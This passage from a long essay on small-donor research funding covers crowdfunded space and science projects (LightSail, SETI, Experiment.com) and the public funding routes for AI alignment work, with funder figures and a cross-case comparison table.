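All three groups mostly paid for measurement or criticism, and seldom for engineering that would make reactors safer. Safecast built instruments and UCS published studies of energy policy, but government and industry paid for the cooling tests and redesigned cores. Criticism was far cheaper. According to the journalist Robert Gillette, the AEC had diverted or left unspent $12 million in reactor safety money between 1965 and 1968, and the $200,000 that UCS spent was less than 2 per cent of that.

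## Donors choosing projects themselves in space science and crowdfunding

People who paid for radiation measurements were worried about their own safety. The public has also paid for research on solar sailing and the search for alien signals, though nobody is in danger or falls ill without it. Donors have often backed one named project, and the sums have been small. The two LightSail spacecraft cost $7 million over ten years, less than the Téléthon raises in three hours of television.

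### LightSail

The astronomer Carl Sagan and two colleagues founded the Planetary Society, an American membership organisation, in 1980. It first wrote to all its members about a single cause in June 1981, after NASA cut its funding for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Members gave more than $70,000 (Howells, 2023, *Harnessing the power of the crowd*). They also paid for searches for planets around other stars before anyone had found one.

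The society's founders had wanted to fly a solar sail since the 1970s. Light carries momentum, so sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and a sail can use that push instead of fuel. On a perfect mirror facing the Sun, the force is *F* = 2*SA*/*c*, where *S* is the power of sunlight per square metre (about 1,360 watts near Earth), *A* is the mirror's area and *c* is the speed of light. The factor of 2 is there because the light bounces back. For LightSail 2's 32 square metres, the force is about 0.0003 newtons, roughly the weight of a grain of rice.

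*The LightSail mission* (Davis, 2025) describes two early failures. A test flight failed in 2001 because of its Russian rocket. In 2005, the full spacecraft, Cosmos 1, which members had helped pay for, was lost when another rocket failed 82 seconds after launch. The society then spent four years looking for money to try again.

Louis Friedman, the executive director, chose the next design with two engineers, Jim Cantrell and Tomas Svitek. They had admired a small NASA sail and decided to build a better one that would fold into a spacecraft the size of a loaf of bread. In *The Story of LightSail, Part 3*, Friedman recalls that they put the cost at about $1.8 million, more than the society could comfortably raise from ordinary members. It needed a major donor to commit most of the money before it could ask the other members. A member in Texas had written on a fundraising letter that he could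 help. Over breakfast he asked Friedman, "If I gave you a million dollars, could you do it?" Friedman immediately said yes, and the board approved the project.

In November 2009 the Planetary Society announced three LightSail spacecraft, the first to fly by the end of 2010 (*Planetary Society to Sail Again with LightSail*, 2009). It finished construction in 2012 but had no launch to a high enough orbit and little money left, so the board put the project on hold for a year. Japan had meanwhile flown the first successful solar sail.

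The society turned to crowdfunding late, asking for $200,000 on Kickstarter in May 2015 and passing that target within days (Chute, 2015). It eventually raised $1.24 million from 23,500 backers, about $53 each. That was 18 per cent of the $7 million total given in The Planetary Society's *LightSail, a Planetary Society solar sail spacecraft*. Spencer, Mansell and colleagues (2020) count more than 50,000 contributors altogether in *The LightSail 2 Controlled Solar Sailing Demonstration Mission*, so the average contribution, including the $1 million from Texas, was at most $140.

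Howells writes that individual gifts paid for the whole mission. This is an exaggeration because the society's account also lists foundations and companies among the funders, and government programmes provided both launches. The free launches also determined the orbits. LightSail 1 flew in May 2015 in an orbit so low that it could only test whether the sail would open. The sail opened after 18 days of checks and repairs by radio, and the spacecraft burned up a week later. LightSail 2 reached 720 kilometres in June 2019, below the 800 Friedman had wanted.

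LightSail 2 had to turn 90 degrees twice per orbit so that sunlight pushed it as it moved away from the Sun and mostly missed it on the way back. *LightSail 2 spacecraft successfully demonstrates flight by light* (2019) reports that the highest point of its orbit rose by about 2 kilometres in four days. The lowest point fell by a similar amount, so at first the orbit became more elongated but no higher overall. Over the next three years, sunlight sometimes raised the orbit but more often only slowed its decay from atmospheric drag. The spacecraft burned up in November 2022. The mission demonstrated what the Planetary Society had promised, that a very small spacecraft could steer by sunlight, and the society shared its data with NASA teams planning their own sails.

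The backers could therefore choose only whether to pay for LightSail. Three engineers had designed it six years before the Kickstarter appeal, and one member's million-dollar donation had made it possible.

### Who rescued the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

NASA began a new search for radio signals from other civilisations in October 1992. It planned to spend $100 million over a decade, according to CSIRO's *Searches for alien life*. Congress cancelled the programme within a year, partly because of the budget deficit and partly because some members thought it was a hunt for "little green men".

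Bernard Oliver, who had worked on the search, asked his former employers, Hewlett-Packard founders William Hewlett and David Packard, for funding. Together with Paul Allen of Microsoft and Gordon Moore of Intel, they promised to cover almost all of the yearly cost of $3 million to $4 million (Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos*). The SETI Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation, took over the work as Project Phoenix. It raised about $27 million over eleven years and observed nearly 800 stars, according to *High-Resolution Microwave Survey to Project Phoenix*, but found no signal.

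The private search cost about $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the $10 million NASA had planned to spend annually. It cost less because NASA handed over equipment that taxpayers had already paid for, and because the institute dropped the planned scan of the whole sky.

The institute asked the public for donations in 2011, after government cuts forced it to shut down the Allen Telescope Array, 42 radio dishes for which Allen had been the main donor. By late August it had raised $226,406 from 2,650 people, about $85 each, according to EarthSky's *SETI searches on* (2011). The donors included Jodie Foster, who had played a SETI astronomer in *Contact*. The array cost $2.5 million a year to run (Truthdig's *Jodie Foster Helps Fund the Search for Alien Life*), so the donations covered about a month of operation.

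Engadget's *SETI comes back from the financial dead* says the money would keep the dishes running for at least five months. That would have required either other income or very low running costs, and Netburn (2011) reported that the institute was combining the donations with other funds. For the longer term, its chief executive hoped the US Air Force would pay to use the array during the day to track objects in orbit. The public appeal gave the institute time to find a larger funder. Four rich men had funded the earlier search for years, with more than a hundred times as much money.

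### Crowdfunded research on Experiment.com

As an undergraduate, Cindy Wu needed $5,000 for a research project, and a mentor told her that nobody funded people like her. In 2012 she and Denny Luan started a website, now called Experiment.com, where researchers ask the public for money directly. Manifund, which publicly lists AI safety projects, works in a similar way. Experiment.com's staff check that the question is clear and the researcher is competent, but no scientific committee ranks the proposals. A campaign usually runs for 30 to 45 days, and backers pay only if it reaches its target.

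Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019), in *Crowdfunding scientific research*, analysed 725 campaigns from the site's first three years. The median target was $3,500, and 48 per cent of campaigns succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of competitive proposals at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder. On average, researchers budgeted 60 per cent for equipment, materials and services, 16 per cent for travel and 3 per cent for their own pay.

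The successful campaigns raised $4.37 million in total. Although the site was full of ecology and student biology projects, $2.64 million of that, or 60 per cent, went to a search for a cure for Batten disease, a fatal brain disease of children. The other 340 or so campaigns averaged about $5,000.

The table shows how each feature was related to success after adjusting for the others and for scientific field and region. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Undergraduates and master's students succeeded 61 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.6, and senior professors succeeded 33 per cent of the time, or odds of about 0.5.

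| Feature | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Progress notes posted before the deadline | 3.8 |
| Leader an undergraduate or master's student, not a senior professor | 3.1 |
| Endorsement from a scientist or someone else | 2.7 |
| Reward for backers, such as a laboratory visit | 2.3 |
| Video | 1.7 |
| Leader a woman, not a man | 1.5 |
| Three or more earlier papers listed | 0.9 (could be chance) |
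| Target twice as large | 0.6 |
| Earlier papers only mentioned or linked to | 0.5 |

Researchers who asked for twice as much attracted only about 40 per cent more in pledges.

These are correlations. Someone who posts progress notes is probably also telephoning friends, so the notes themselves may have little effect. Sauermann and colleagues suggest that backers may enjoy helping students, that students may work harder on their campaigns, or that professors may bring ideas that other funders have rejected. The weak link between earlier papers and campaign success is still striking, because papers count for so much in ordinary grant applications. Journalists, however, were more likely to cover campaigns that listed specific papers.

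### What backers respond to

Wu estimated that 70 per cent of donors to an average campaign already knew the researcher, according to The Journalist's Resource's *In bleak funding climate, academics turn to crowds to finance research*. Michael Pirrung, a chemistry professor in California, had imagined a thousand strangers giving $5 each to prepare a cancer drug for testing, but most of his backers were relatives and former students. He was short of his target until one donor, who had read about the campaign on a blog, supplied the last $3,000. Pirrung thought the campaign took about as much time per dollar raised as a formal grant application.

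*Engaging the public or asking your friends* (Hase, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 576 backers of science projects on a Swiss crowdfunding site. Of these, 45 per cent knew the researchers and 34 per cent were scientists, compared with 8 per cent of the Swiss population. Backers who knew the researchers gave 28 per cent more, and those who saw a personal story behind the project also gave more. Their ratings of the project's scientific quality made no difference to how much they gave. However, most backers rated the quality highly, and the survey left out people who looked at a project and decided not to give.

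An experiment gives a better idea of how people judge research when they don't know the researchers. For *When Citizens Judge Science*, Franzoni, Sauermann and Di Marco paid members of the public to read one of four real proposals from Experiment.com, on subjects ranging from Alzheimer's disease to conflicts between people and otters in Florida. They collected 2,350 evaluations. When people explained their ratings of a project's likely benefit to society, 75 per cent of the answers concerned the importance of the problem, 19 per cent the science and 1 per cent the team.

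People did give some weight to scientific merit. When the researchers asked participants to score it separately, that score predicted whether they would recommend funding even better than the expected benefit did. The researchers also offered each participant a bonus of a dollar or less to keep or donate, and 39 per cent donated it. Richer and better-educated people were more likely to donate but no more likely to recommend a project. A vote would therefore represent the public better than a collection would, even if the collection asked for only a dollar.

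### Whether projects delivered and backers returned

There is much less evidence on what happened after the money arrived. *Exploring Novel Funding Strategies for Innovative Medical Research* noted in 2020 that researchers had published very little about whether crowdfunded projects are completed. Even a larger study of 1,815 campaigns, *Attuning signals in scientific crowdfunding* (2025), looks at what helps them reach their funding targets. Pirrung's campaign led to a journal article, but nobody has shown how typical that is. Sauermann and colleagues think fraud is unlikely, because campaigns rarely succeed without early support from friends and relatives, and a fraudster would hesitate to involve them.

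The evidence on returning backers is also thin. In the Swiss survey, 19 per cent of respondents had supported a crowdfunded science project before. Only 13 per cent of the backers contacted replied, and repeat backers were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. A few people do return often. The Journalist's Resource interviewed a retired science writer who had backed 14 projects, and a retired dog trainer who had backed four, all about animals. But someone who gives because a former student asked has no particular reason to back a stranger's project.

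The platforms have stayed small. Experiment.com had raised about $10 million by 2022, according to Hase and colleagues, roughly the value of fifty average NSF grants. In 2008 Cancer Research UK opened a site where donors could choose among its projects, but had closed it by 2018. Experiment.com's founders now also have a charity, the Experiment Foundation, which runs grant competitions on subjects that larger funders choose. One offered $75,000 for 19 projects on protecting areas of the sea, about $4,000 each.

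### What direct choice favours

In the data, small requests succeed more often, and presentation and personal ties matter more than a scientific record. Nearly all the projects are short, partly because of the platforms' rules. A campaign with a deadline and an itemised budget suits a field trip or a batch of laboratory tests, and a scientist with a ten-year programme would rarely think of starting one.

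Sauermann and colleagues found no sign in their sample that the public won't pay for abstract research. Projects to discover something did as well as projects to build something, and campaigns that dwelt on their risks did no worse than the rest. But the sample contains only ideas that someone thought the public would understand. Pirrung believed that many projects could never be explained well enough to try crowdfunding them. The way people judged the four proposals suggests he was right, because readers who look mainly at the importance of the problem will struggle with research whose problem takes an hour to describe. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested by offering the public a range of abstract proposals.

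Long projects can attract small gifts, as LightSail did, but LightSail had a membership organisation that survived two lost rockets and a year without progress. The main argument against paying for long research through separate campaigns is the number needed. If each successful campaign raises $5,000 and 48 per cent succeed, a researcher who costs $100,000 a year would have to run about forty campaigns every year.

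## Small donors in AI alignment so far

A pooled fund combines many gifts and lets appointed grantmakers choose the recipients, which can spare researchers from running forty appeals a year. From 2022, people worried about AI could give to two such funds, but both closed in 2026. Others gave directly to research groups or to projects listed online. Donors, some of them rich, gave about $8.6 million through the main routes open to the public in 2025, while the field's largest funder gave $409 million.

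### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's appeal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical alignment research from 2000 until about 2022. In an appeal to the public, MIRI (2018) described itself as a "math/CS research nonprofit". It appealed again in 2019, then made no public appeal for six years. MIRI (2024) attributed the pause to large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to a decision to scale back its alignment research.

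MIRI asked for $6 million in December 2025. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, or roughly $5,150 each. MIRI calls them small donors, and few of them could have influenced it alone, but on average they gave about a hundred times as much as a Téléthon viewer. About 50 people gave around $5,000 or more, so the typical gift was probably well below the average. The 155 returning donors averaged about $7,200, and the 195 new ones about $3,500. These averages are slightly too high because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person. Nearly a third of the money arrived on 31 December, when a matching offer was about to expire.

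The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had promised to match the first $1.6 million donated to MIRI. That brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, five and a half times as much as the 350 donors combined. Those donors had supplied 11 per cent of the $16.3 million total.

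The anonymous gift was close to the amount MIRI still needed to reach its target. If the 350 donors had given half a million dollars more, the anonymous donor might have given half a million less, leaving MIRI with the same amount. Under the matching offer, other donors' gifts did increase the total, because MIRI would have lost any part of the $1.6 million they didn't match.

Little of this money pays for alignment research. MIRI now wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it works mostly on public warnings and policy. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. Most of the research is about governance, such as how countries could check that others were keeping a treaty. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical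 alignment research" but gave no figure. The 350 donors' gifts would cover less than three months of the whole budget.

In the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI wanted donors who would accept a range of experiments, many of which would fail, and that people who wanted to buy a specific product should donate less to MIRI. The employee cited an ambitious research project from 2020 and 2021 that had produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet. The employee may be right, but a small donor has no way to check.

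### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where their money or time will do the most good.) Anyone could donate to the fund or apply for a grant. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. These figures cover grants, so they don't show how much the average donor gave.

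Most managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had other jobs in AI safety and assessed applications part-time. The fund specialised in grants that larger funders didn't make. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an earlier account of the fund's work, explains that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, usually gave hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at a time. A researcher who needed a few months' salary often had nowhere else to apply.

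The fund paid out $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. They thought small grants needed full-time staff and that they could do more good in their other work. Some of the grants they were most enthusiastic about went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, which created legal work and risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers also pointed out that few others funded AI safety when the fund started, while several large grantmakers now funded much of the same work. They believed donors had trusted them in particular, so they did not pass the fund's name to a new team.

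About $3.7 million was left, of which roughly $0.9 million went to start a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers set aside the other $2.8 million for people who had already applied, and sent most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where large donors share the work of choosing grants. Evaluators there recommend projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For example, funders giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. At the start of November 2026, Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and the funders have since decided on the grants.

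This was probably a sensible way to spend the balance, because the old managers kept control of it and Lightcone Commons waived its 5 per cent fee. But Lightcone Commons does not give small donors a new place to donate, because it asks funders to join only if they have a real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round.

### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. In August 2022, it opened the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) to the public to pay for work on risks from advanced AI, engineered germs and nuclear weapons. Its grantmakers investigated projects and applied two extra tests, according to *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025). A recipient needed a public case for its work that a wide range of donors could follow. Ideally, it would also benefit from having many donors, for example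 because it had to show its independence from the AI industry.

Longview Philanthropy reported that its *Emerging Challenges Fund* received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, which would be about $690 each. But 2,171 is probably the total number of donors since the fund opened. When the fund closed, its page put the number of donors since August 2022 at "more than 2,000", so if 2,171 people gave in 2025 alone, nearly everyone who gave in earlier years must have given again that year. If 2,171 is the total, fewer people gave in 2025, and the average that year was above $690.

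The money figures are more consistent. The fund granted more than $3.5 million over its life, or about $1,600 for each of the 2,171 donors. Longview listed $1.29 million in grants for 2024. Subtracting that and the $1.5 million for 2025 from the total leaves about $0.7 million for the fund's other years.

None of the 2024 grants paid for technical alignment research. The largest, $733,000, went to six European civil society groups working on the EU's AI law. The others supported technical experts in government, advice on AI and biosecurity policy, talks between Americans and Chinese, and work on non-nuclear deterrence. In 2025 the fund supported some research, including tests of what AI systems can do and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon.

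Longview stopped accepting donations to its public fund in 2026. It explained that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors. Its private *Frontier AI Fund*, for people giving more than $100,000, raised $20 million in its first nine months. Its monthly average was about thirty times what the public fund granted per month over its four years. Two thousand donors also need receipts, reports and answers to their questions, and Longview could move more money by spending that time on one rich client.

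### What is still open to small donors

The Transformative AI Fund started in August 2026 with about $1 million and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who used to run AI grantmaking at another foundation. It accepts donations of any size and mostly makes grants below $150,000 to new projects in technical safety and AI policy. EA Funds argues that most individuals will achieve more by giving through a fund than by choosing recipients themselves. Individual donors hear mainly about well-known groups, which tend to need the money least. A fund receives thousands of applications and can spread its legal and payment costs over many grants.

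These are good arguments for a well-run fund, but donors can't yet tell whether this one is well run. By 1 November it had published none of its grants. It has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and asks people to judge it by those.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, tries to help with such judgements by assessing the evaluators themselves. Its Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on two evaluators since 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. After both announced that they were closing, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready to be assessed. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when there should be grants to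 examine.

Giving What We Can still passes donations it received before October 2026 to the two old funds for their final grants. It will hold most donations received since then until it finishes the 2027 evaluations. This caution is probably right for an organisation whose donors rely on its research, but someone who gave in October 2026 out of concern about AI may wait half a year before the money reaches anyone.

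On Manifund, researchers post proposals publicly, and donors can fund a project directly or give money to a "regrantor", someone with a budget who picks projects independently. Manifund moved about $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025, an average of $41,000 each, and $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. The average project received much more than the typical $3,500 target on Experiment.com, partly because major donors also use Manifund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors but has no public way to give, supplied $1.75 million of the 2025 total and $2.77 million of the 2026 total.

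Some research groups also appeal directly to donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) asked for $400,000 towards its 2026 work. It studies how AI systems come to adopt particular characters and how they might bargain without disastrous conflict.

### What the major funders give

The table uses Manifund's figures for the main grantmakers in AI safety, in millions of dollars. Most of the 2026 figures are forecasts or targets.

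| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34 | 64 | Main round, including expected payments |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private information |
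| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Estimate from ten months |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its replacement | 1 | 4 | Estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; it has published no list of grants |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | Its own target |

The 2025 column adds up to about $565 million, almost three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to nearly $1.8 billion, but more than a third of that consists of planned funding from Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis and an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

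Some money appears twice in the table, such as the Tactical Opportunities Fund's gifts through Manifund. The table leaves out Lightcone Commons because several of its funders also give through organizations in other rows. Moskovitz's giving is the hardest to count only once. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. He also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and the $10 million for MIRI, and it isn't clear whether Coefficient's billion includes either amount.

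Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes different figures. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's $409 million is the total of the published grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The $351 million and the $409 million include some of the same grants, so they shouldn't be added together. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Coefficient to move in the "neighborhood of $1 billion" from Good Ventures, and that amount shouldn't be added to the other figures either.

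Besides alignment research, these totals include courses, computer security, policy and forecasting. In 2026 Coefficient approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in nine years. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

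The $8.6 million figure for the public routes in 2025 is the sum of $1.8 million for MIRI, $1.5 million for the Emerging Challenges Fund, $1.2 million in grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, and $4.15 million through Manifund, excluding the Tactical Opportunities Fund's share. It overstates what small donors gave to alignment research, because rich people also use these routes and much of the money went to policy and publicity, but it leaves out gifts made directly to other research groups. Even if those gifts doubled the total, the doubled total would be about 4 per cent of what Coefficient gave.

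### Money from AI companies and their staff

AI companies do much of their alignment research themselves, and their grants to outside researchers have been modest compared with Coefficient's. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are chosen. Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, so adding the whole £27 million to the table would count some money twice.

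Other companies offer smaller sums or pay in kind. Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI systems, has committed $5 million to safety research. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for its training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, but they can't use it to pay salaries.

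The giving expected from people at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could be far larger than everything else in the table. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several separate promises, all in shares. The table values the shares at $87.64 each, the closing price on 23 November.

| Promise | Estimated value ($ billion) |
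|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 74 |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | 49 |
| Shares pledged by employees | 21 |
| Total without the founders | 144 |
| Pledges by the seven founders | 118 |

The founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their shares, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts with no deadline for passing money on to working charities. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for distributing money.

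No one knows how much of this will go to alignment research. Anthropic's recent charitable gifts include $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco, and the first recipients were a food bank, a shelter and a toy collection. But even 1 per cent of the $144 billion, spread over ten years, would provide $144 million a year for alignment, about 17 times the amount given through the public routes in 2025.

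Broader forecasts of giving from AI wealth already include Anthropic, so adding them to the Anthropic figures would count the same giving twice. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked an expected $40 billion a year in new giving to share sales by two companies. EA Funds cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Both figures cover giving to every kind of charity.

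All of this depends on what AI companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money invested in AI, so the field's oldest funders could lose money at the same time as its newest ones. Small monthly gifts from people in ordinary jobs would be less exposed, although a crash that size might also hurt the rest of the economy.

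### Why some groups still ask for small gifts

Giving $1,000 to a group that Coefficient would have funded fully anyway may do very little for that group, because Coefficient can give it $1,000 less and spend the money on its next choice. The small donor has then paid for that next choice without knowing what it is. People in the field call this "funging", from "fungible". It is crowding out in reverse, because the large funder gives less when the public gives more.

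An Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, argued that small donors can avoid this by paying for work that major funders won't support, or for groups that would do better with a wider range of funders. Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, says that groups Coefficient thinks well of can still be short of money because they want other funders, because their extra plans fall just below its standard, or because its staff haven't had time to look at them.

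Independence is the most lasting of these reasons. An organisation that tests AI companies' products loses credibility if those companies fund it. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay calling for bolder individual giving, says that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Some large funders are also independent of the companies, so METR doesn't need small donors to stay independent. But when most of a field's money comes from one foundation, researchers who disagree with that foundation may struggle to find other funding.

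How much small gifts can help an organisation depends on its size. MIRI's 350 donors covered more than a fifth of a year's budget, enough to keep a reduced programme going if a major donor left. Redwood will receive about $35 million a year from Coefficient. It would need about 5,000 donors giving $690 each to match a tenth of that, more than twice as many donors as the Emerging Challenges Fund ever reported.

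Speed is a weaker argument for small donors than it was two years ago, because large funders' money now reaches many of the small, urgent projects that once depended on individuals. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* suggested that individuals act as "angel donors", who find new organisations needing less than $250,000 and pass the promising ones on to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *We need unhobbled donors* says that good projects still often wait three to six months for a decision. But Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all in 2026. It decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, while the Long-Term Future Fund quoted six to eight weeks.

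Large funders can still be wrong about what matters. Coefficient Giving admitted it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of it. The fund's money helped because someone with different views was choosing the grants, though its donors were not small. A public pooled fund could help in the same way if its managers disagreed with Coefficient often enough.

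Large funders avoid political work more than any other kind. In the United States, gifts to groups that can lobby without limit aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations prefer not to make them. Donations to a candidate's campaign are capped at $7,000 per person, so a thousand people can give far more than one billionaire. *We need unhobbled donors* emphasizes this advantage, which is real, but people who give for this reason are funding politics rather than alignment research.

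## What the cases share and where they differ

The two pooled funds that let the public pay for work on AI risk lasted nine years and four years. Most of the older movements lasted for decades, although each donor usually gave far less. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Source of concern | How it collected | Typical gift | Years sustained | Who chose the research | What could count as success | What happened afterwards |
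|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March of Dimes | Fear for one's own children | Coins and house calls every January | Coins; 41 cents per American in 1954 | 17 before the vaccine | A lay president with scientific advisers | A vaccine | Donations fell for ten years |
| Cancer charities | A common and often fatal disease | Drives, monthly payments, wills, shops, races | Probably under £40,000 per will; monthly average unknown | Over 80 | Scientific committees; federal agencies in the US | Longer survival, though campaigners promised a cure | American campaigners lost influence; British giving continued |
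| French Téléthon | Families' experience of muscle disease | Television and local events every December | Under €50 (estimate) | 39 | Patients and parents | Finding a gene, then a treatment | Giving continued, with Duchenne still incurable |
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation | Families' experience of the disease | Local events | Unknown | 71 | The foundation, jointly with companies | A drug for the underlying defect | A $3.3 billion royalty sale; families kept giving |
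| Ice Bucket Challenge | Friends' videos and two well-known patients | Social media | Probably under $65 | Eight weeks | Reviewers, staff and trustees | A gene or a drug | Most new donors did not return |
| Nuclear safety groups | Distrust of official assurances | Letters to members | $33 at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1986 | About 50 at UCS | Boards and staff | A changed rule or a reliable measurement | UCS kept its members and moved to other subjects |
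| Space and crowdfunding | Curiosity, or a friend's request | Appeals for one project | $53 for LightSail on Kickstarter | 45 at the Planetary Society; about a month per crowdfunding campaign | Whoever proposed the project | A finished flight or experiment | The society flew again after losing a spacecraft |
| AI alignment | Fear of very capable AI systems | Online appeals and pooled funds | About $5,150 at MIRI in 2025 | 9 and 4 for the two funds | Grantmakers or the groups' own staff | No agreed measure | Both funds closed as major donors gave more |

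Small donors did not choose the research in any of these cases, although crowdfunding backers could choose whether to fund a finished proposal. The cases differ more in what donors could recognise as success. Donors could see whether a vaccine worked or a sail opened, but people who give to alignment research have no agreed result to look for.

### What kept people giving

An identifiable victim seems to help more with the first gift than with later ones. Showing sick children helped both the March of Dimes and the Téléthon raise money. The Ice Bucket Challenge also had identifiable patients, Pete Frates and Pat Quinn, who had ALS, but most of its donors gave only once. The Union of Concerned Scientists has kept members for half a century without featuring a patient.

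The March of Dimes after 1955 is a good test of several other explanations, because the public no longer feared polio but little else about the organization had changed. It kept its local chapters, its January campaign and Basil O'Connor, and it went on paying polio patients' hospital bills. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that contributions still fell for ten years. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor ended the payments in 1960. Contributions did not regain their 1954 level until the 1980s, when a dollar bought a third or less of what it had in 1954.

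So local volunteers, a yearly ritual, visible services and a trusted leader could not together hold up income once people thought the danger had passed. Each has a better record where the concern lasted:

- Volunteers' local events bring in a quarter of the income of AFM, the French patients' association behind the Téléthon.
- A fixed weekend in December has carried the Téléthon through weak years. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Téléthon plus de 78 millions d'euros de promesses de dons* gives totals of €94 million for 2011 and €88.1 million for 2012, and pledges fell again in 2013. On the other hand, Jerry Lewis's American telethon had an equally fixed date and ended anyway, and Cancer Research UK's largest source of income is wills, which nobody repeats yearly.
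- Paying patients' bills gave the March of Dimes something to show before it had a vaccine. UCS offers its members no comparable service.
- O'Connor was important to the early March of Dimes, but Cancer Research UK raises far more without a leader of similar prominence.

The effect of believable progress on giving is harder to judge. The March of Dimes raised more every year from 1947 to 1954 as a vaccine came closer, and families kept giving to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation after its drugs arrived. But the Téléthon set its record in 2006, long before regulators approved the gene therapy that AFM had helped to start, and AFM's president still tells viewers that 90 per cent of rare diseases have no treatment (AFM-Téléthon, *Laurence Tiennot-Herment*). Progress probably helps most when plenty of work remains, since complete success hurt the March of Dimes.

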